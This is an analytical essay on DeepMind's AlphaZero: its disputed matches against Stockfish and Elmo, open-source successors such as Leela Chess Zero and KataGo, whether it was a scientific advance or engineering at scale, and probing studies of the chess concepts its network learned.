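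Shogi programmers thought Elmo's 1 GB hash table was too small, and they questioned the rule that made it resign after it had evaluated its position as nine pawns down or worse for ten moves in a row. DeepMind had also switched off Elmo's "entering king" rule. A shogi king that reaches the far side of the board is very hard to trap, so tournaments let a player claim a win in some of these positions by counting pieces. Elmo was also no longer the best shogi program. It finished outside the top five in a tournament in November 2017.

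Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the search program that Elmo runs on, noted that AlphaZero's rating had levelled off 100 to 200 points above Elmo's, and expected other programs to catch up within a year or two. The match result implies a lead of about 400 points. The most likely reason for the difference between these estimates is that the ratings came from games played at one second per move, and DeepMind found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Elmo did.

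### The rematch

The *Science* paper of December 2018 replaced the 100-game chess match with one of 1,000 games.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
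| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |
| Elo lead | about 100 | about 52 |

According to the Chess Programming Wiki, DeepMind gave Stockfish the settings it had used in the final of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), including tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. Stockfish could now manage its own time. AlphaZero followed a much cruder rule, spending a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

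AlphaZero's lead was about half what it had been. Chance could have moved the 2017 figure by some 35 points in either direction and the new one by about 8, so the drop is probably real. Better conditions for Stockfish may explain part of it. But the share of draws also rose from 72% to 84%, perhaps because both programs made fewer mistakes with more time, and this compressed the scale further. Even if AlphaZero had won every game that was not a draw, its lead would have been only about 56 points. (Albert Silver reports a performance of +104 Elo for the rematch, which does not fit the score.)

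Silver and colleagues state in *Science* that AlphaZero played the 1,000 games against the 2016 TCEC champion, which was Stockfish 8. They ran a separate match against the development version of 13 January 2018, which was close to Stockfish 9, and AlphaZero won both matches by a large margin. Secondary accounts disagree about which version played the 1,000 games. Some name Stockfish 9 or a development version, and the Chess Programming Wiki lists several versions before giving a total of 155 wins and 6 losses.

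By the time the paper came out, Stockfish 10 was available. When duncan (2018) asked in *Alphazero news*, another TalkChess thread, whether AlphaZero would beat the latest version, Matthew Lai of DeepMind declined to speculate. He added that AlphaZero had also changed since the paper, and that an engine's improvements usually look bigger against its own earlier versions than against a different opponent. Kaufman thought AlphaZero would probably lose to Stockfish 10 under TCEC conditions. Nobody outside DeepMind could check, so DeepMind's announcement that AlphaZero was the "strongest player in history" went further than the published chess results.

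Another participant, Bojun Guo, asked why DeepMind had still not used TCEC's time limit of two hours plus 15 seconds per move. That was the limit in 2018, but the 2016 season, whose settings DeepMind was copying, had allowed three hours.

DeepMind also tested the complaint about openings in two ways. In one, it gave Stockfish a strong opening book, and AlphaZero still won the match. In the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, Pete (2018) noted that Stockfish now won a substantial number of games with the white pieces. The book was one reason. Another was that DeepMind had added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeating the same game, which Silver and colleagues acknowledge led to more losses.

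The other test, the closest to how engines normally compete, used the opening positions from the 2016 TCEC final. It produced the weakest of DeepMind's chess results. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero won "convincingly", but *Alphazero news* gives the score as 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses, a lead of about 31 Elo points. Two equal programs would split their wins at least that unevenly in roughly one match out of nine. Many of the TCEC openings favour one side, which gives both programs more chances to win and to lose.

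The time-odds matches are more impressive. Stockfish kept its full three hours while DeepMind cut AlphaZero's time. According to the *Science* paper, AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, though some accounts say Stockfish drew level at those odds. Pete and McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, report from the paper's chart that Stockfish came out ahead only at thirty to one, so the break-even point was somewhere between the two. At ten to one, AlphaZero examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

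This result makes it hard to attribute AlphaZero's victory to a modest mismatch in hardware, since a machine a tenth as fast would still have beaten Stockfish 8. The hardware was unequal, though, because AlphaZero had four TPUs in addition to the 44 processor cores that both programs had.

In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo in the rematch. It also beat a second strong program, Aperyqhapaq, and beat Elmo again at the faster time limits of the 2017 computer shogi championship. With a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time, it still won 46% of its games. These results are a fairly good answer to the worry that AlphaZero was tested against a single outdated opponent.

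### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Lai told forum members that the program was too closely tied to Google's systems to release, and that the team thought the ideas mattered more than the code. DeepMind had published the algorithm in enough detail for others to build their own version.

Linscott and other programmers had already announced Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that used AlphaZero's method, in January 2018. Volunteers ran its training games on their own computers rather than in a company's data centre.

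Leela first played in TCEC in April 2018, in the lowest division, where it lost 25 of its 28 games, drew two, and won one because its opponent crashed. Within a year it had reached the superfinal, a 100-game match between the season's top two engines, where it lost to Stockfish by one point. It beat Stockfish in the next season's superfinal, in May 2019, and again in April 2020.

Leela's two TCEC wins were independent evidence that DeepMind's results were not a product of its match settings. Leela used the same basic method as AlphaZero. In 2017, Wolff Morrow, a leading American correspondence player, had predicted that AlphaZero would probably not reach the semifinals of a fair competition such as TCEC.

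TCEC does not settle the hardware question either. When Leela won in 2020, engines like Stockfish had 88 processor cores and engines like Leela had four consumer graphics cards. But the organisers published those conditions in advance, so developers on both sides could prepare for them.

### A small network inside Stockfish

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a type of neural network called NNUE (the initials of "efficiently updatable neural network" in reverse), which came from computer shogi. The network is small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Because a move changes only a few squares, the program can adjust part of its previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search and used the network to judge the positions the search reached.

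Stockfish 12, released that September, reportedly won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. Leela has not beaten Stockfish in a superfinal since the change.

| TCEC season | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2019) | hand-written | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 15 (2019) | hand-written | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| 17 (2020) | hand-written | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 18 (2020) | hand-written | 53.5 | 46.5 |
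| 19 (2020) | with NNUE | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| 20 (2021) | with NNUE | 53 | 47 |
| 21 (2021) | with NNUE | 56 | 44 |
| 23 (2022) | with NNUE | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 24 (2023) | with NNUE | 52 | 48 |
| 25 (2023) | NNUE only | 52 | 48 |
| 26 (2024) | NNUE only | 57 | 43 |
| 27 (2025) | NNUE only | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 28 (2025) | NNUE only | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Stockfish had already won back the title in season 18, before it had a neural network. Over the four superfinals up to that point, Leela took 202 points out of 400, so the two engines were about equal. In the nine since, Leela has taken 401 out of 900, or just under 45%.

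Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that Stockfish scored 57.5% in the season 28 superfinal. This is almost identical to AlphaZero's 57.45% against Stockfish 8, but the two figures do not represent the same superiority. Every engine in TCEC plays from openings that the organisers choose, and lopsided openings produce more wins and losses, which widens score margins that draws used to narrow. Only 43 games in the season 28 superfinal ended in draws, compared with 81 in season 14.

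In season 29, which ended in April 2026, Leela missed the superfinal. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the qualifying scores as 35 points for Stockfish, 34 for a newcomer called Reckless and 31 for Leela. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59–41. It was Stockfish's nineteenth title and its twelfth in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

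Leela is not far behind, however. Blass (2026) notes in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* that Leela did better in its recent superfinals than Reckless did in the S29 Superfinal. Leela has also won some shorter TCEC events since 2020, including the January 2023 Cup, where it beat Stockfish 8.5–7.5 in the final. Stockfish won the November 2026 Cup final against Leela 12.5–11.5.

### Evaluation and search

AlphaZero differed from Stockfish 8 both in how it evaluated positions and in how it searched. The matches of 2017 and 2018 could not show how much each difference contributed to the results. Stockfish's developers later replaced its evaluation but kept its type of search, which helps to separate the two effects.

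The case for learned evaluation is now very strong. Stockfish's developers spent years refining their hand-written evaluation formula, then deleted what was left of it in July 2023. Kaufman partly predicted this in 2018, when he argued that the best engine would probably combine neural networks with alpha-beta search, although he expected the network to run on a graphics card.

The case for AlphaZero's particular search is much weaker. Silver and colleagues wrote in *Science* that its success "calls into question the widely held belief" that alpha-beta is inherently better for chess and shogi. Leela's two titles support that claim. Later results give less support to their suggestion that averaging suits neural networks better than alpha-beta does. In the preprint they noted that alpha-beta programs with networks had never been able to compete with those using faster, hand-written evaluations.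 NNUE removed that obstacle by making the network fast. An engine that examines many positions with a small network can evidently beat one that examines far fewer with a large network.

We can't conclude that alpha-beta is the better search, because Stockfish and Leela run on different hardware and Stockfish has been tested so heavily. By November 2026, its volunteers had played more than 10 billion games to decide which changes to keep. Stockfish is the strongest chess engine in the world, and although its evaluation of positions is learned, its search is still largely hand-built and contains many rules of thumb designed by people.

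Leela has also moved away from AlphaZero. In 2022 its developers replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. By late 2024 they were training most of its networks on games from earlier self-play runs instead of generating new ones. Its recent results are therefore only weak evidence of how AlphaZero's original design would do against a modern Stockfish.

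## Scientific novelty or engineering at scale

People who called AlphaZero a breakthrough meant different things by it. A breakthrough can be a new idea, a new combination of known ideas, a new fact about what a method can do, or a new level of performance. The matches against Stockfish and Elmo support the claim about performance, at least against the versions DeepMind tested. To judge the other claims, we need to know what researchers had already built.

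### Where the parts came from

Self-play is nearly as old as computer game-playing. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that scored positions with a weighted sum of hand-chosen features and adjusted the weights by playing against a copy of itself. The copy kept its weights fixed during a game and adopted the other player's weights if it lost. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new one beat it. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues cite Samuel when they describe AI researchers' old ambition to create programs that learn for themselves.

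Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network. His 1992 backgammon program, TD-Gammon, started with random parameters and learned by playing against itself. After each move, it shifted its estimate for the previous position towards its estimate for the new one, a method called temporal-difference learning. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players, although its strongest versions also received some hand-designed features as input. A neural network had therefore progressed from random to expert play without a teacher 25 years before AlphaZero appeared.

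Chess proved harder. Silver and colleagues list several programs that learned to evaluate chess positions:

| Program | How it learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess (1995) | neural network with 175 hand-designed features | won 13% of games against the engine GnuChess |
| KnightCap (2000) | neural network, starting from piece values set by hand | human master level |
| Meep (2009) | weighted features, starting from random weights | beat international masters in 13 of 15 games |
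| Giraffe (2015) | neural network, self-play | about international master level |

Matthew Lai wrote Giraffe as a master's thesis and was later one of AlphaZero's authors. All four programs relied on hand-designed features and used alpha-beta search. None came near the best conventional engines.

AlphaZero's search method, Monte Carlo tree search, came from computer Go. Plaat dates it to 2006 and calls it a paradigm shift, because researchers since the 1950s had learned to consider every move, whereas the new method deliberately skipped some. Go programs became much stronger with it but stalled at the level of strong amateurs. Chess programs that used it remained much weaker than those that used alpha-beta search.

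Researchers had also tried using neural networks to narrow down the moves in Go. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, trace that idea to a 1999 paper that Wunsch co-wrote. They add that nobody had scaled such systems to anything near AlphaGo's size.

### Expert Iteration

The closest precedent is Expert Iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed at University College London and described in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The training loop is essentially the same as AlphaZero's. A neural network (the "apprentice") learns to imitate a tree search (the "expert") and then guides the next searches.

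The two teams even chose the same target for the network to imitate, the share of the search's visits that each move received, which AlphaZero records as **π**. Anthony and colleagues compared a network trained on this target with one trained on the single move that the search chose. Both networks failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, their visit shares are similar, so training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them and can focus on positions where the choice matters.

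The finished program, trained without human games, won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move. It won 59.3% when MoHex ran ten times as many. MoHex 1.0 was the latest champion available to the public, but not the strongest version. Anthony and colleagues put its successor about 250 Elo points higher on a slightly larger board. So Silver and colleagues were a little generous when they wrote in the preprint that this work had improved on the state of the art in Hex.

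Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the Hex program played some games out to the end to evaluate positions, alongside its value estimates. It began by imitating an ordinary tree search, whereas a random network guided AlphaGo Zero's search from the start. The largest difference was in computing power. Anthony and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much in training.

Neither team seems to have taken the loop from the other. According to a footnote in the Hex paper, its first version came out after DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper to a journal but before the journal published it. That version had only a policy network. The Hex team developed its value network before AlphaGo Zero appeared and published it afterwards. Anthony and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero as an independent development of their algorithm, and Silver and colleagues cite the Hex work as "*AlphaZero*-like".

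### What AlphaZero added

AlphaZero contains very few new ideas. It differs from AlphaGo Zero mostly in what DeepMind removed, and AlphaGo Zero's training loop closely matches one used for the board game Hex.

The case that AlphaZero combined existing methods in a new way is stronger, but most of the credit for the combination belongs to the earlier programs, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the original AlphaGo as a combination of learning from expert games, self-play and tree search with learned networks. The computer scientist Sarah Dean similarly judged in November 2026 that AlphaGo combined standard pieces. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) breaks AlphaGo Zero's advance down into a network design from image recognition, a single network for policy and value, and Expert Iteration.

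The World Economic Forum (2017) called the merging of policy and value into one network AlphaGo Zero's "algorithmic breakthrough". The merging did make the program much stronger, but Anthony and colleagues had also given one network both outputs, for much the same reason: it made the search faster and the value estimates more reliable.

Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who used to work at Google, rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026 and rates its originality more highly. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, he says its "core conceptual breakthrough" was to use neural networks to make the search manageable. Jang and Dean can both be right, because a combination of standard methods can work better than most people expected. Experts thought a Go program as strong as AlphaGo was a decade away, even though most of the methods it used had already been published.

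The strongest case for calling AlphaZero a scientific breakthrough is that its success in chess was an informative experimental result, because the method could easily have failed. In 2017 there were good reasons to expect it to. Its kind of tree search had done badly in chess, neural networks had been too slow to compete with hand-written evaluation, and AlphaGo's network design suited Go much better. Tanksley and Wunsch quote Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying it was "far from clear" that such a program could compete with specialist engines. Hassabis had an interest in making the result sound surprising, but the record of earlier chess programs supports him.

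The experiment showed that the method is sufficient, but not that every part of it is necessary. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents QZero, a Go program that learns by self-play without any search during training. Search was the "expert" in both Expert Iteration and AlphaZero, so QZero is evidence that self-play can teach Go without the part that Anthony and colleagues considered central.

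### Four hours on 5,000 chips

The widely reported speed with which AlphaZero mastered chess, four hours, depended on a large amount of hardware. The preprint by Silver and colleagues describes a run in which 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the games and 64 newer ones trained the network. Generating games for the full nine hours took 45,000 chip-hours, or a little over five years on a single chip. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours, or 20,000 chip-hours, which is about 2.3 years on a single chip. With half as many chips, reaching that point would have taken roughly eight hours.

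The full run produced 44 million games, or about 1,360 per second. Each game used 3.7 seconds of one chip's time. At 40 milliseconds per move, that allows about 92 moves, or 46 for each player, which is a normal length for a chess game. At 800 simulations per move, the full run required more than three trillion simulations.

Self-play can be spread across many machines because no game depends on the others in progress. Anthony and colleagues point out that each search's result fits into less than a kilobyte, so even machines with slow connections can share the work. A company with thousands of chips can therefore complete years of play in an afternoon. *Properly used AI could pave the way for a new renaissance*, an opinion piece in European Scientist, concludes that the four hours of training reflect "extraordinary processing power, not a scientific breakthrough". That is correct about the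 training time, but it leaves open whether another method would have achieved as much with the same processing power.

### Camacho-Collados's criticism

José Camacho-Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, published the best-known scientific criticism of the preprint within weeks of its release. According to The Register's *Checkmate*, he objected that AlphaZero had far greater computing resources than its opponents, that DeepMind had not released its code, and that the preprint showed only games AlphaZero won. He also criticised the match settings. The Register added that other machine-learning experts had told it privately that the project was "cool" but not quite the scientific breakthrough that headlines described.

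The complaint about resources covers both training and play. Camacho-Collados calculated that a single TPU would have needed about two years to train AlphaZero, which agrees with the 2.3 years for the first four hours. But Stockfish's strength also came from a huge amount of computing, because its developers had tested their changes in vast numbers of games. It would be odd to count AlphaZero's preparation against it and ignore Stockfish's. The objection to the match hardware was fairer, but the 2018 rematch largely answered it, since AlphaZero could win with a tenth of Stockfish's time.

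His point about the selection of games was sound. The preprint included ten games against Stockfish, all wins. *truth from zero* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, also criticized DeepMind for releasing only ten "hand-picked wins" out of 100 games. AlphaZero lost none of those 100, so the missing games were draws and other wins. But it had lost 24 games in the matches from set openings and eight to Elmo (The Register reported ten), and these losses would have shown its weaknesses. Camacho-Collados said that papers usually include such examples so that other researchers can build on them.

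DeepMind declined to answer The Register because the work was under peer review. The paper passed review and appeared in *Science* a year later, according to an update to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). DeepMind also released many more games, including some that Stockfish won.

DeepMind never released the code, so that part of the criticism still stands. Tanksley and Wunsch argue, however, that independent rebuilding gave stronger confirmation than shared code would have. Rerunning a program repeats its hidden mistakes, whereas a new version written from a description can succeed only if the description is right. Volunteers did this for chess with Leela. In Go, Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat top human players 20–0, and the Chinese company Tencent released PhoenixGo, another strong program. These programs aren't evidence for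 the scores of DeepMind's own matches, but they leave no reasonable doubt that the method works.

### The falling cost of a rebuild

ELF OpenGo confirmed the method but used a great deal of computation. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that Facebook trained it on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks, or roughly 74 GPU-years. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, then built KataGo, which surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type. That is 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of the computation ELF used.

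KataGo is harder to compare with AlphaZero itself. Wu puts AlphaZero's main Go run at about 41 TPU-years, which would be only three days on 5,000 chips. The 13 days given in *Science* would be about 178 TPU-years if all the chips ran throughout. A TPU-year and a GPU-year are also different amounts of computing. The comparison with ELF is more reliable because Wu could play KataGo against it and both teams used the same hardware.

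To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one improvement at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement in KataGo | Speed-up | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Search a quarter of moves deeply and the rest quickly | 1.37 | no |
| Force the search to try odd moves, then drop the failures from the training data | 1.25 | no |
| Let distant parts of the board influence each other in the network | 1.60 | no |
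| Train the network to predict the opponent's reply as well | 1.30 | no |
| Train it to predict the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 | yes |
| Add Go-specific inputs, such as stones that are open to a certain kind of capture | 1.55 | yes |

The technique in the row on deep and quick searches addresses a weakness in AlphaZero's design. Each game produces only one result for training the value estimate, but the search produces a training target for the policy at every move. More games would help the value estimate and deeper searches would help the policy, so using a fixed number of simulations per move is a compromise. KataGo searches most moves quickly to finish more games, and trains only on the positions it has searched deeply.

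Predicting who will own each point helps for a different reason. It produces a separate error for every point, which directly shows where on the board the network misjudged the position. This has to be inferred when the network is trained only on the game's result.

The six factors multiply to a speed-up of about 9. The four general improvements account for a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones for 2.6. Wu thinks 9 is an underestimate because the test runs lasted only two days and several of the techniques were becoming more useful as training went on. He attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to infrastructure and implementation.

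More efficient methods have not ended the demand for computing power. KataGo's developers needed far less computing to reach ELF's level, but they then used much of what they had saved to go further. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of KataGo's weaknesses, reports that its latest networks had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as the original run.

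By 2026 individuals could do this kind of work. Jang says that a project that once took a team of DeepMind scientists and millions of dollars now needs "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". He credits AI coding assistants as well as better methods. The website of his program, AutoGo, describes it as an open-source network trained from self-play, with ideas from AlphaGo Zero and KataGo. But Jang advises others to start with expert games and get a working player before they try training one from scratch. The price is also lower because Jang already knew that the approach would work, while DeepMind had to pay for experiments that failed.

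*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess network trained from random play on eight GPUs in two and a half days. The run used 3.25 million games and about 100 billion simulations, roughly a thirtieth as many simulations as AlphaZero used. With 100,000 searches per move, the program scored 53% against Stockfish 13. But Braun limited Stockfish to 200,000 positions per move, while Stockfish 8 examined 350 times that many every second in DeepMind's first match. The program is very strong for the amount of computation used to train it, but the test does not show that it would match AlphaZero.

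Braun's account also shows how much engineering goes into such a result. Several changes that looked promising, including some that improved one part of the system, did not produce a stronger player. Braun does not credit the player's final strength to any one choice.

### What more computing power buys

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how playing strength depends on computing power. He chose Hex because its board can be any size, which makes the difficulty easy to vary. Using his own version of AlphaZero, he trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He played the snapshots against one another and against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards this small. The training took about 500 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards.

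For each board size, Jones plotted the best strength any network reached with a given amount of training. Between random play and perfect play, ten times the computing power added about 500 Elo points, so doubling it added about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three against a player with half as much. Perfect play required seven times as much computing power with each step up in board size. The pattern was so regular that Jones could predict results on larger boards from those on smaller ones.

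Jones notes that a very simple model gives the same odds. Each player draws one random number for each unit of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the opponent's computing power draws two thirds of all the numbers, so it has a two-thirds chance of drawing the highest. Perhaps each program has a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computing power, and the program with the best strategy wins. Jones offers this only as a suggestion, since the match could be a coincidence.

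Strength rose smoothly with computing power and fell smoothly with board size. He had also wondered whether it would jump at some point, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key principle of the game, but he found no such jump.

More training could also replace search during play. With each tenfold increase in training, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until it was hardly searching at all. If the same is true of chess, AlphaZero's long training helps explain how it could beat Stockfish while examining so few positions.

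These figures come from small boards and a game with very simple rules, and Jones says the smoothness might be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results by Neumann and Gros for Connect Four and Pentago, but those games are also small. Jones also anchored the Hex ratings to perfect play, which no one can do for full-size chess or Go.

### Whether needing scale makes it engineering

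The sceptical argument is that AlphaZero's parts already existed, a university team had the same training loop, and playing strength rises predictably with computing power. On this view, DeepMind's contribution was to spend more than anyone else, and AlphaZero was engineering rather than new science.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew a different conclusion from the same kind of evidence in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first but later holds them back, and that general methods that can use increasing computing power eventually overtake these programs. He named search and learning as the two main methods of this kind, and chess and Go were among his examples. AlphaZero combines search and learning and fits this pattern well.

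KataGo tests how far the lesson goes. Go-specific knowledge made its training 2.6 times faster, and Wu found that predicting ownership and score still helped when the test programs were near professional strength. He concludes that AlphaZero succeeded without such knowledge but was "far from obsoleting" it. Sutton's argument allows for this, because it concerns what happens as computing power keeps growing. A 2.6-fold speedup is useful when training on 27 GPUs, but a laboratory with thousands of chips can get the same result without it by using more computation.

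Methods differ greatly in how much they gain from computing power, so the bitter lesson does not imply that computing power is all that matters. The Hex experiments give a rough measure of the difference. Anthony and colleagues found that doubling the number of iterations in an ordinary tree search made it win 56% of games against the original, a gain of about 42 Elo points. Adding a trained policy network made it win 97%, a gain of about 600 points. Matching that gain through search alone would take about 14 doublings, or some 20,000 times as much computing per move, even if the gain from each doubling never shrank. Adding the network only halved the search's speed.

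"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" also compared Expert Iteration with the reinforcement learning method from DeepMind's original AlphaGo. Both methods started from the same network. For an equal number of network evaluations, Expert Iteration learned stronger play, and its results varied little between runs. An organisation that had put 100,000 times as much computing into one of the weaker methods would have gained much less from it.

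The later savings also count against the sceptical argument. It makes more sense to separate the finding, that self-play with search can surpass decades of specialist work in chess, from the cost of first demonstrating it. If only cheap results were scientific, AlphaZero's would have been engineering in 2017 and become science once KataGo had cut the cost. DeepMind's wealth explains why it demonstrated the result first, and also meant that few others could check it straight away.

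The sceptics have a stronger case when they question how much AlphaZero explained. Plaat calls these programs breakthroughs but says that "experimental and engineering advances" drove Deep Blue, TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, and that a comprehensive theory of deep reinforcement learning is still future work. Jones could predict a Hex program's strength from its computing budget, but he could only guess why the relationship took the form it did.

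## Superhuman play, perfect play and understanding

A program that can beat every human player is superhuman. A program that plays perfectly never makes a mistake, whatever its opponent does. A player who understands a game grasps why a good move is good. Press accounts of AlphaZero often treated these as the same thing, but each can exist without the others. A program that looked up every move in a complete table of best moves would play perfectly without understanding the game, and a chess coach can understand a plan well enough to explain it but still lose to a pupil who uses it.

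*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) defines perfect play as choosing an optimal move in every legal position, as judged by a program that has solved the game. Perfect play does not necessarily get the best results against fallible opponents. A commenter on *truth from zero* pointed out that a player who wants the highest possible rating should steer such opponents towards their mistakes, which perfect play does not require.

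AlphaZero's matches could not show how close it came to perfect play, because its opponents made mistakes too. Nobody has solved chess, shogi or full-size Go. In chess, researchers have tabulated perfect play only for positions with seven or fewer pieces, and some of those wins take more than 500 moves. In December 2017 *truth from zero* proposed testing AlphaZero on such endings and on games small enough to solve. A reader suggested Nim, which has a simple rule for winning, and other researchers later tried it.

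### Strogatz's claim

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, made the best-known case that AlphaZero had done more than win. His essay, *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine* (2018), appeared in the New York Times three weeks after the *Science* paper. He wrote that AlphaZero displayed a "breed of intellect that humans have not seen before" and that it "seemed to express insight". DeepMind had used similar language that month, crediting the program with "its own intuitions and strategies".

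Strogatz gave several reasons. AlphaZero took risks and sacrificed pieces, and in one game it made a decisive move by retreating its queen to a far corner in the middle of an attack. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so it had to be better at choosing which ones to examine. It had also discovered the principles of chess by itself, whereas older engines had "no real understanding" because programmers had to supply those principles.

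The last reason is weak because it concerns where AlphaZero's knowledge came from, not whether the program understands anything. The same reasoning would imply that Stockfish gained insight in 2020, when its developers added a learned evaluation function.

A week after the essay, TechTalks' *The problem with anthropomorphizing artificial intelligence* objected that Strogatz attributed human traits to software. The article says AlphaZero has no "mental model of the game" and is "just optimizing to produce a certain type of result", namely a winning move. It warns that words like "intuitive" encourage readers to expect that such a program will soon be able to solve any problem.

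TechTalks is right that beautiful games are poor evidence of a mind, since the beauty may exist only for the person watching. But "just optimizing" describes only how AlphaZero was trained. To score well, the network may have had to learn something like a model of the game.

The same disagreement had come up over AlphaGo. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that Lee Sedol called the program creative after its 37th move in their second game. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. One of those engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean basically agrees. The code is simple, but most of what the program learned was stored in its networks' parameters, which nobody wrote and which are hard to interpret.

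### Looking for human concepts

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether a network trained without any human games represented the ideas people use to talk about chess. The team came from DeepMind and Google Brain and included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion.

Their network had 20 main layers, each of which passes 16,384 numbers, called activations, to the next. For every concept and every layer, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula for predicting the concept from a small selection of those activations. They took some of the concepts from the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested most of the probes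 on 30,000 others.

The researchers scored the numerical concepts with *r*², which is 1 if the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall score of a position, *r*² was very low early in training but above 0.75 by the tenth layer once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. The researchers also ran probes on the raw board input, to check that the network's own processing was responsible, and probes for random numbers in place of concepts, to check that a probe could not fit arbitrary values. A second training run gave similar results.

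One finding bears directly on TechTalks' objection. A probe of the network's activations could detect fairly reliably whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. The network was running without search, so it must have learned to work out something about the opponent's next move by itself, which is at least a small piece of a model of the game.

Other concepts were missing or hard to find, particularly those involving pawns. Some of the probes' errors were also informative. In all 12 positions where the probe most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search will play the exchange out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

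McGrath and colleagues stress that probing finds correlations. A network may contain information it never uses, or represent something that tends to accompany the human concept. A high *r*² therefore shows that the information is there, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found the pattern of activations that corresponded to a known strategic theme and strengthened it while the network chose moves in puzzles on that theme. The network solved more of the puzzles, so at least some such patterns influence its choice of move.

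The researchers mainly wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They started with positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for candidate concepts, which were patterns of activations that were consistently stronger along the chosen line, or consistently weaker if the plan was to prevent something.

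Most candidates were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. First, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in the relevant positions. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and dropped 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

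Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of what was left. Three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world, and the fourth was just below. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved a new set on the same concepts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

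| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
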